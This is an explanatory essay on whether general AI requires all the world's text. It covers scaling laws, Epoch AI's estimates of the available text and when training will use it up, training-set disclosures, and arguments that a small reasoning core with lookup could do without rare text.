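# Does general intelligence require all the world's text? Data requirements and AGI timelines

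## What it means for an AI to have enough data

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The closest systems today are large language models, which acquired most of their knowledge from trillions of words of human writing, such as web pages, books, news articles and computer code. The world's supply of such writing is finite, so forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend in part on whether a general system needs ever more text or could do without most of it.

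### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes in text as tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. The ratio varies a little. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted 22.9 billion tokens in 16.2 billion words of web pages, or about 0.71 words per token. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters it has.

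Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Given "She put the kettle on and made a cup of", a decent model might assign 60% to "tea", 30% to "coffee", and the rest to other tokens. The training program then checks which token actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable in that context. It does this for every token in the training text.

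Loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss here is 0.51 if the writer put "tea" and 1.20 if the writer put "coffee". A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would score 10.8. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text, and lower is better. The average can't reach zero, because the same words can be followed by "tea" in one text and "coffee" in another.

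Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and it is useful because of what the model learns in the process. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, list grammar, semantics and broad knowledge of the world. Later stages of training build on this. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. For instance, it might write fifty solutions to an algebra problem while a program checks the answers, and training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier improvements came mostly from larger models, more data and more computation in pretraining.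 The amount of pretraining text is therefore only one part of what goes into a current system, though it is the part that the best-known formulas describe.

### How loss depends on size and data

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell smoothly as the models grew, by about 5% for each doubling of the parameters. The gains shrank if they increased either model size or data while holding the other fixed. But they expected the need for data to grow slowly. In their fit, the best number of tokens rose only as the 0.27 power of compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, so they concluded that most of any additional compute should go into a larger model.

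Developers made language models larger while keeping the amount of training data about the same. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the schedule for the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). Kaplan's team had used the same schedule whatever the length of the run, which made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to. With 10,000 times the compute, a model should be trained on about 12 times the data under Kaplan's exponent,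 but 100 times under equal scaling.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by using Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as much data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. This made data as important an input as model size. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, thought the more efficient training method should bring advanced AI closer, except to the extent that finding the data became a practical problem.

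Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in a formula, now the standard example of a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would suffer, because text is partly unpredictable. It is the tea-or-coffee problem, averaged over everything people write.
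- A/N^α is the penalty for finite size. A model with few parameters can't represent all the patterns in the text, however long it trains.
- B/D^β is the penalty for finite data, and it shrinks as the model processes more tokens.

Some of the original constants were far off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a published graph and found that the DeepMind team's fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085 (originally 411), α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the best use of a given amount of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the original constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had also used a ratio of about 20 for Chinchilla.

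The table below shows the corrected formula's results for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, and for several ways of enlarging it. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the models in the last three rows take the same amount of compute to train.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
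| Starting point | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 10 times the data | 10 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.160 | 0.066 | 2.044 |
| 100 times the data | 10 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.160 | 0.028 | 2.006 |
| 100 times the parameters | 1 trillion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.032 | 0.153 | 2.003 |
| 10 times each | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

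The first tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by 0.087, the next by 0.038, and a third would lower it by 0.016. The size penalty stays at 0.160, so even unlimited text would leave this model at 1.978. Adding only parameters also has a limit. A larger model gets more out of each token, but with 200 billion tokens its loss can never fall below 1.970. Increasing data and parameters together lowers the loss clearly more for the same money.

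These small differences may still matter. The same formula gives 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, and that gap accompanied a difference of nearly eight points on MMLU.

The formula has limits that matter for arguments about running out of data. It is a fit to experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating such curves as universal theorems. It also assumes a steady supply of fresh text, which *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) calls the "data-abundance assumption." That paper proposes a modified law for models that train repeatedly on the same text. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often deliberately go far past this ratio because a small model with a lot of training is cheap to run. A trillion-token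 training set may therefore reflect the cost of serving customers more than what the model needed to become capable.

### Three questions about "enough"

Arguments about whether text will run out before AGI arrives tend to run three questions together:

1. Does any general intelligence, however it learns, need about as much text as today's models process?
2. Do present training methods need that much, or more, to produce one?
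3. Would all the text there is be enough for present methods to produce one?

Humans seem to show clearly that general intelligence does not require all the world's text, since people become generally capable on a small fraction of the words used to train a language model. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats humans as a proof of concept that such efficient learning is possible. How easily a machine could learn as efficiently is a separate question.

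For present methods, the scaling law relates the amount of training text to loss, but it doesn't specify how low the loss must go before a system counts as general. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, suggest a way to approach this question. The part of the loss above E measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. If even an expert can't tell them apart over a long stretch of work, they argue, the model must be at least as competent as the person. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play superb Go in a style no human would use. Their method therefore gives an upper bound on the data needed, because a model might become general well before its text passes for human.

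Even if present methods need 100 trillion tokens, a better method might need a thousandth of that, so we could not infer how much data general intelligence itself requires. Training on 100 trillion tokens, or on all the tokens in the world, might also not be enough, because the text might lack something that a general system has to know. And if all existing text would be enough, half of it or even one percent might be enough too.

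If no learner of any kind could become general on less data, then present methods couldn't either. That inference is valid, but the human example undermines its premise, so it does little to support the claim that AGI must wait for more text.

If text is scarce only because current training methods need so much of it, better algorithms could remove the shortage. But if the available text leaves out essential skills, developers will need data from other sources, because learning more efficiently from the same text won't fill that gap by itself.

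### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's essay usefully distinguishes between data quantity, quality and coverage, any of which can fall short. Quantity is how much data there is of a kind the developer already has; a developer short on quantity might want more articles like those on Wikipedia. Quality is how well the skills shown in the data are performed. Expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems are higher quality than sloppy ones. Coverage is which knowledge and skills appear in the data at all. Training data that contains finished financial spreadsheets, but no record of anyone building one, has a gap in coverage.

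The scaling law has a variable for the quantity of data, D, but none for its quality, which affects the constants instead. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters, so a token count means little unless one knows what the tokens are. In a survey of research on data selection, Schmidt and colleagues report substantial redundancy in training text and find that the most useful examples vary with the task and the budget.

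The formula has no term for coverage. The loss is an average over text like that in the training set, so a skill missing from that text doesn't affect it. A model could in principle come very close to E without having learned how to run a particular factory machine. This seems to me the main reason to be wary of inferring a requirement for AGI directly from a loss curve.

### How much AGI has to cover

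How much a gap in coverage matters depends on what the system is meant to do, and definitions of AGI differ on this. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) describe AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, which they divide into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They exclude specialized job skills and physical abilities, and they don't require one system to have everyone's combined expertise. They use the term "Replacement AI" for a system with a much broader range, which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

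Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky used the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could therefore qualify while lacking many human abilities. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* gives one of Karnofsky's examples, AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a new technology. Such a system would need training data that covers research in depth, but might need very little about unrelated fields such as plumbing or probate law.

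Whether an AI counts as AGI can depend on the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that AI had already reached AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and found that evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported it only under definitions based on task performance. Aguilera Briones also cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Both estimates predate much recent progress, but the 69-year gap between them suggests that forecasts can depend heavily on wording.

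A broader definition generally requires more coverage because it adds tasks, and many of those tasks depend on knowledge that people rarely write down. A system that must replace the whole workforce needs to know how a particular hospital schedules its operating rooms, or how a mechanic tells from the sound that a bearing is failing. A system that must match one educated adult doesn't need to know these things in advance, but it must be able to learn them on the job, as an adult would. The better a system learns after training, the less its training data has to cover. The models of 2025 were weak at this kind of learning, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories.

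## How much human text exists and how much has been used

Nobody has counted all the world's text, and any total depends heavily on what it includes. The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Villalobos and colleagues thoroughly revised it in 2024.

### What would count as all the world's text

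Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is the easiest text to obtain and the starting point for most open training sets. The indexed web, meaning all pages that a search engine can find, is about four times larger. Search engines can't reach the deep web, which consists largely of social media posts behind a login. The other sources are private messages, email, books and speech. The table gives estimates by Villalobos and colleagues, except for the last two rows, which are rough calculations from other numbers in their paper.

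| Kind of text | Tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 75 billion distinct pages |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | About 250 billion pages in Google's index |
| Closed platforms | About 760 trillion | Posts on four large platforms, scaled up by their share of web traffic |
| Instant messages | Over 1,000 trillion | 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps |
| Email | About 625 trillion a year | 300 billion emails a day, if one in ten is unique |
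| Speech on YouTube | At most about 30 trillion | Ten years of uploads, with someone talking throughout |
| 100 million books | 14 trillion | About 140,000 tokens per book |

Books are a small part of the total. The private categories are the largest and the least certain. Scaling up from Facebook gives about 3,000 trillion tokens for all closed platforms, but scaling up from Reddit gives 140 trillion, so the 760 trillion estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. The figure for messages also seems to contain an error, because the paper converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens when it should be about 7.

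Villalobos and colleagues estimate that even if a developer could get all the posts and messages, this would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. Using the data would also gravely violate privacy, and it belongs to several competing companies. The researchers' main estimate therefore covers only public text.

### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the number of pages in Google's index from search results. If a word appears on one in every thousand pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should have about 250 billion pages. They did this for 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is rough. They took their counts from Google's interface for programmers, and the ordinary search page shows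 only about half as many results for the same words.

The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. Combining these values with a central estimate of the number of pages gives around 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues instead simulated the full range of each input and got 510 trillion, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

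Much of this text does little to improve a model. Epoch AI cites one team that got its best results after discarding about 90% of the raw text in Common Crawl, and another whose filters removed only about 30%. It concludes that a developer could use between 10% and 40% of web text, not counting duplicates, without much loss of performance. Training on the same text several times also has some benefit, which Epoch AI treats as multiplying the supply by two to five.

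With middle values, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion distinct tokens, and counting each three times gives 300 trillion. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion figure therefore measures useful training, and the amount of distinct text is only about a third of that.

As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much text people produce. They estimated that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled this by the number of internet users in other years, and got a total of 3,100 trillion. This total includes the deep web, so it is an upper bound for the indexed web and doesn't narrow the estimate much.

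The 2022 version of the paper estimated the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. Two years later, the estimate was 30 times higher because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than hand-picked collections of books and papers, and that moderate repetition of training data does little harm. The supply therefore depends on training methods as well as on what people write, and another such finding could change the estimate again.

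Epoch AI does not seem to have updated the estimate since June 2024. Its page for the paper by Villalobos and colleagues still carried that month's figure in May 2026, and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, published in October 2026, cites the 2024 version.

### When training would use all of it

"Full use" in this forecast means that a single training run uses all of the roughly 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections of the largest training sets. One starts from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and extends the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year. The other starts from projected compute and assumes 20 training tokens per parameter. The median date for full use is 2028, and Epoch AI gives an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

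These dates assume compute-optimal training. Overtraining brings them forward because it spends the same compute on a smaller model and more text. If a developer uses k times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of C operations, at six per parameter per token, pays for this many tokens:

D = √(20kC / 6)

Overtraining by a factor of 5 therefore multiplies the amount of data by √5, or about 2.2, and overtraining by a factor of 100 multiplies it by 10. A much smaller training run can then use up the supply of text.

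| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Compute at which one run uses 300 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2028 |
| 5 times | 100 | 5.4 × 10^27 | 2027 |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2025 |

Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10^28 FLOP for the first case, because they project a supply of about 400 trillion tokens by then. How far developers overtrain is largely a business decision. Epoch AI found that overtraining by up to 100 times could be the most profitable choice, depending on demand, because smaller models cost less to run. But overtraining a very large model is expensive. Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by nearly 100 times, and the 70-billion-parameter version by only about 10.

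Demand for text can quickly catch up with supply. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts annual growth at 4 times for pretraining compute and 3% for web text. Compute-optimal data rises with the square root of compute, so 4 times the compute calls for twice the data. A developer who starts with 30 trillion tokens would want 60 trillion after one year, 120 trillion after two, 240 trillion after three and 300 trillion after about 3.3 years, when compute has grown a hundredfold.

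If the web grew by 3% a year, the supply would rise to about 330 trillion tokens over the same period, which would postpone full use by less than two months. Even growth of 10% a year, the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues considered, would postpone it by only about half a year. The size of the supply matters more than its growth. The developer would run out after 1.7 years with 100 trillion tokens, and after about 5 years with 1,000 trillion.

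Developers could still make progress after that point by enlarging their models while training on the same 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could achieve up to another hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training, although it would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute. They expect this approach to sustain three to six more years of slowing progress before a plateau.

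The corrected scaling law from Besiroglu and colleagues can be used to estimate how much the unused text would help. Increasing the training data from 30 trillion to 300 trillion tokens lowers the data penalty from 0.024 to 0.010. This reduction is about half the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. The estimate is only rough because the law is a fit to much smaller training runs.

### How much text developers have used

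The table lists training-set sizes for some of the larger models whose developers have disclosed them. The counts up to August 2025 are from a list kept by Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 0.37 trillion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 2025 | 30 trillion |
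| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | 2025 | 23 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |

DeepSeek says it trained its V4 models on "more than 32T" tokens, and the technology news site The Decoder reports 33 trillion for the larger one. Epoch AI's list also gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but 23 trillion for the smaller model OpenAI released on the same day. The difference is unexplained, so the larger number is hard to rely on.

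The leading American laboratories disclose very little about the size of their training sets. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the official template asks for the amount only "within broad ranges", to protect trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The top range is "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives only that range, as does Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* reports that Google does the same for Gemini 3 Pro, xAI for Grok 4.5 and Meta for Muse Spark. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has just 3 billion parameters, falls in the same range, so readers can't tell from these summaries which developer is closest to using up the supply of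 text.

Several Chinese developers have published token counts in their technical reports, but AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found an EU summary from only one of them, MiniMax.

Researchers can roughly estimate undisclosed token counts from training compute. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough to train on about 41 trillion tokens with compute-optimal training, or about 91 trillion with fivefold overtraining. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gives a wider range of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for frontier models.

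The forecast's historical trend implied that the largest training sets would have about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Alibaba's training set was above that trend in 2025, and DeepSeek's was well below it in 2026. No developer has disclosed a count close to 300 trillion, so the 2025 date for hundredfold overtraining seems to have been wrong. Some developers do overtrain that heavily, but with less compute. Alibaba overtrained Qwen3-235B by about 80 times, using about nine times the compute-optimal amount of text, but needed only 36 trillion tokens.

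A shortage of text is probably not the reason for the slower growth in pretraining. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, attributes the slowdown to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in the article estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 AI processors. The article describes a pause in the growth of pretraining rather than an end to it.

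If the largest undisclosed run used about 90 trillion tokens and data use doubles every year from now, a training run would reach 300 trillion in the second half of 2028. Starting from DeepSeek's 33 trillion, it would get there in early 2030. The original median of 2028 still looks possible, though a little early, and 2026 is almost certainly too early for compute-optimal training. A lasting shift of spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning would delay the date further.

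### Limits that bind earlier

All these dates are based on the assumption that every developer can use the indexed web. A developer with only Common Crawl would have about 26 trillion usable tokens, or roughly 80 trillion with repetition. If its training set started at 30 trillion tokens and doubled every year, it would run out of text in about 1.4 years instead of 3.3.

The large laboratories run their own crawlers to collect more text, but site owners can keep them out. Both OpenAI and Anthropic state that their crawlers respect paywalls and robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should not access. Copyright and contract disputes make the remaining text more expensive to use. AIAL notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over the alleged scraping of user comments, and Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* mentions a $1.5 billion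 settlement over claims about Anthropic's training data. It is unclear how much text these limits remove, because the estimate of 300 trillion does not account for them.

Developers partly make up for this with text that the estimate leaves out. OpenAI lists transcripts, user conversations and material written by experienced professionals, and Anthropic lists licensed data and physical texts it has acquired. Paying people to write is useful for particular skills but is not a realistic way to enlarge the total supply. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

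Machines write far more cheaply than people, but repeated training on model output can make a model's own writing more uniform and less realistic. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, though only some of that ends up on public web pages. For V4, DeepSeek filtered its web data to remove "batched auto-generated and templated content", according to The Decoder. If a growing share of new pages is machine-written, the supply of human text must be growing more slowly than the web, and developers will have to discard more pages to find it.

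The supply is already short for many languages. In August 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reported warnings from Chinese experts that high-quality Chinese text was running out. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content by the count Stan cites, compared with 49% for English. If the 300 trillion tokens were divided in those proportions, about 4 trillion would be in Chinese and 147 trillion in English. Much Chinese writing is on closed platforms such as WeChat, which don't share data with outside developers, and publishers have begun to prohibit training on their text. In June the Chinese government announced plans to build national training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, healthcare and finance.

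The 1.3% may well be too low. Estimates of English's share of the web range from 20% to 59% in the sources that Villalobos and colleagues compare, and they suspect that both Google and Common Crawl underrepresent the non-Western web. Still, DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about eight times the 4 trillion tokens, so Chinese developers evidently don't depend on Chinese text alone. A model can learn algebra or programming from English and use it in Chinese. It is much less likely to learn the details of Chinese court procedure that way, so the shortage is more serious for coverage than for general ability. The same is true for languages with far less text, such as Breton. OpenAI already generates synthetic data for languages with little specialized training data.

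## The argument that rare text is unnecessary

A shortage of text matters much less if developers can leave out most text without making their systems less general. The usual argument that they can starts from the fact that a few words, facts and skills appear constantly in writing, while a huge number, which researchers call the long tail, hardly ever appear. If the long tail adds little besides trivia, AGI might need a few trillion well-chosen tokens rather than a few hundred trillion.

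### How rare the long tail is

Word counts roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the most common one, the third appears a third as often, and so on. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed the law exactly, the 100 most common words would make up 46% of all text. The 40,000 rarest words would make up only 14%, and the single rarest word would appear about once in 570,000 words.

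Some facts also appear in text much more often than others, and models are much worse at the rare ones. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, sorted the chemical elements by how often they appear in a large training set and asked models for their atomic numbers. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters answered correctly for only 17% of the rarest fifth of the elements.

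### The premises and a worked example

The argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence consists of reusable skills, such as deduction, planning and learning from examples.
2. These skills recur across very many documents, so a small share of all text is enough to teach them.
3. Rare text mostly adds facts.
4. A system can look facts up when it needs them.

If all four hold, AGI doesn't need the long tail in its training data.

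The table uses invented frequencies to show why the argument is attractive. It compares a training set of 300 trillion tokens, about the whole supply by Epoch AI's estimate, with a random 1% sample of that set.

| Item | Frequency | Appearances in 300 trillion tokens | Appearances in 3 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common reasoning pattern | 1 in 10^6 tokens | 300 million | 3 million |
| Specialist technique | 1 in 10^10 tokens | 30,000 | 300 |
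| Obscure fact | 1 in 10^12 tokens | 300 | 3 |

Suppose that a model has to see something 1,000 times to learn it, though the real number varies with the item and the model. The model would learn the reasoning pattern even from the 1% sample, where the pattern appears 3,000 times as often as it needs to. The obscure fact appears too rarely even in the full supply, so the system would have to look it up. The specialist technique is a problem for the argument that rare text is unnecessary, because the model would learn it from the full supply but not from the 1% sample.

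A developer could select passages instead of sampling at random. If each of the 30,000 passages that show the technique is 1,000 tokens long, keeping them all takes 30 million tokens, or 0.001% of the smaller training set. But it is hard to know which rare passages are worth keeping, and a filter that removes text because it is rare would remove these too.

### Do skills recur while facts stay separate?

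Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested something close to the second premise. They took two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data. For 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones, they estimated how much each document contributed to the model's answer. Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model without the document, so they used influence functions, a statistical method that approximates the effect.

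A document that helped a model calculate the slope of one line tended to help with other slopes, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They almost never contained the answer to a reasoning question, but many showed a procedure, such as a formula or code for finding a slope. Ruis and colleagues also found signs that a random sample of text is more likely to miss the important documents for a fact than for a reasoning problem, as the argument predicts.

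The study covered only two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, and the researchers chose tasks on which the models already scored at least 80%. A skill that a 7-billion-parameter model has learned this well is probably common. The results therefore support the premise for elementary mathematics, but do not show how often the skills of, say, a structural engineer recur.

There is also good reason to expect skills and facts to behave differently. A learner can finish learning addition because one rule covers every sum, but isolated facts have no such rule, so there are always more to learn. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of the year in which an organization was founded. A model might narrow it down to about 500 plausible years, but picking the right one still takes about 9 bits of information, and each additional organization takes another 9.

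A developer can even teach some reasoning with almost no facts. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), training models first on abstract, structured data improved their later training on language, code and mathematics. The experiment shows that part of reasoning can be separated from knowledge, but it doesn't show how large that part is, because the models still trained on ordinary text afterward.

Solving a problem usually takes both general principles and specific facts. *From Models to Microtheories* (2024), which extracts general principles from models, gives the example of a dropped pencil. Predicting that it will fall requires knowing about gravity and also that a pencil is denser than air. The extracted principles covered less of a medical exam question set than of a general science one, apparently because medicine has fewer reusable principles and more one-off facts. The first premise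 is therefore more plausible for mathematics than for medicine. A doctor who reasoned very well but knew no medicine would be of little use unless the missing facts were quick to find.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher and founding member of OpenAI, has turned the argument into a proposal for building models. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that pretraining does two unrelated things, filling a model with knowledge and making it intelligent by exposing it to the patterns of thought in the text. He wants to keep only the intelligence, in a "cognitive core" that contains problem-solving strategies and looks up most facts elsewhere.

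Karpathy guesses that a core of about a billion parameters could be very good. In 20 years, people might have a productive conversation with such a model, which would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. The largest models today have around a trillion parameters, but Karpathy thinks they use most of that capacity to memorize the internet, much of which is "slop and garbage" such as strings of stock tickers. This also bears on the third premise, because a lot of rare text contains no facts or skills worth learning, and developers can drop that text whatever they think of the rest.

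Karpathy goes further and suggests, as a hunch, that memorized knowledge may do harm. He thinks models rely on what they have memorized, so they do badly when a task differs from anything on the internet. People are poor at memorizing, which forces them to look for general patterns.

Two of Karpathy's qualifications matter for the question of data. First, he would remove only esoteric knowledge from the core and keep a basic curriculum, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't reason through a problem without outside help. Second, he says developers would probably make the core by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The larger model might have trained on the entire long tail, in which case a small core would show that a finished system needs little knowledge, but not that developers could make it with little text.

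Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, had assessed the idea three months earlier, after Karpathy wrote about it on social media, and found part of the case persuasive (*Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke 2025). GPT-3 scored about 44% on the MMLU exam questions, while a recent Gemma model 58 times smaller scored about 65%. Distillation helps explain this, since a small model learns from the probabilities a larger one gives to every possible next token, which carry far more information than the actual next token alone. It also seems wasteful for a model to run through parameters that store the order of the kings of England when someone wants help with their email.

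But Goedecke doubted that the most useful models would ever be strong reasoners with almost no general knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples and only later apply it more widely, so a model that loses the examples might lose the technique too. Good reasoning may also depend on broad abstractions, and Goedecke cited Anthropic research in which larger models had better ones. A small model asked about dogs activated only a pattern for "dog", while a larger one also had recognizable patterns for "animal" and "pet".

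Later results are consistent with both views. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, report that a model with 3 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro 94.3 to 91.7 on a 2026 mathematics contest but trailed it 70.2 to 91.9 on graduate-level science questions. They started from an ordinary pretrained model and used larger models as teachers, so their result is better evidence about model size than about training text.

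### Can a system look up what it doesn't know?

Models can use information in their context, the text they are currently working with, more easily than information they absorbed in training. Karpathy compares what a model absorbed in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and notes that a model answers questions about a book much better with the relevant chapter in its context. By Patel's figures, Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version stores about 0.07 bits per token of training text but uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than understanding, but *Latent learning* (2025) also suggests that models may use information in their context more flexibly than information in their parameters.

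Looking up a fact also takes much less text than learning it. A search engine can find a fact that appears on only one page, which a model could not learn from any amount of training on other pages. That page must exist and be accessible, so a system that looks things up still needs rare text to consult.

The storage can be part of the model itself. Pouransari and colleagues built small models with a separate bank of parameters for specialized knowledge. They sorted the training documents into nested groups by topic and gave each group its own block of parameters. To answer a question, the model fetches only the blocks for that topic. This also protects rare knowledge during training, since text about unrelated subjects no longer overwrites it. Accuracy on the rarest elements rose from 17% to 83%. The researchers still trained the memory bank on the rare text, so the system depended on that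 text even though it stored the knowledge separately.

Lookup can fail when a problem depends on many facts at once. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) describes a reasoning puzzle with a very large number of possible paths to the answer. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed at it even when given the necessary facts as text. A small model solved it almost perfectly with the facts stored in its parameters, after training that continued long after it had fitted its data. The puzzle was artificial, and newer large models may well do better, since the two tested are now very old. Still, in this case knowledge was more useful when a model had trained on it at length than when it was supplied as text.

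A more general objection is that knowing what to look up takes knowledge. For example, excellent methods for scheduling exams so that no student has two at once can be found under the name "graph coloring". Someone who has never heard the term might not realize that the problem has a name, and could spend a week devising a poor solution. A model with no knowledge outside its core would often be in this position.

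I think this objection limits the argument without defeating it. A few sentences are enough to learn that graph coloring exists and roughly what it is for, though the research on it fills many books. A system could know a little about nearly everything and look up the rest, which is close to Karpathy's basic curriculum. But that curriculum might have to be very broad, and some of it would come from fairly rare text.

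### Rare skills and unwritten ones

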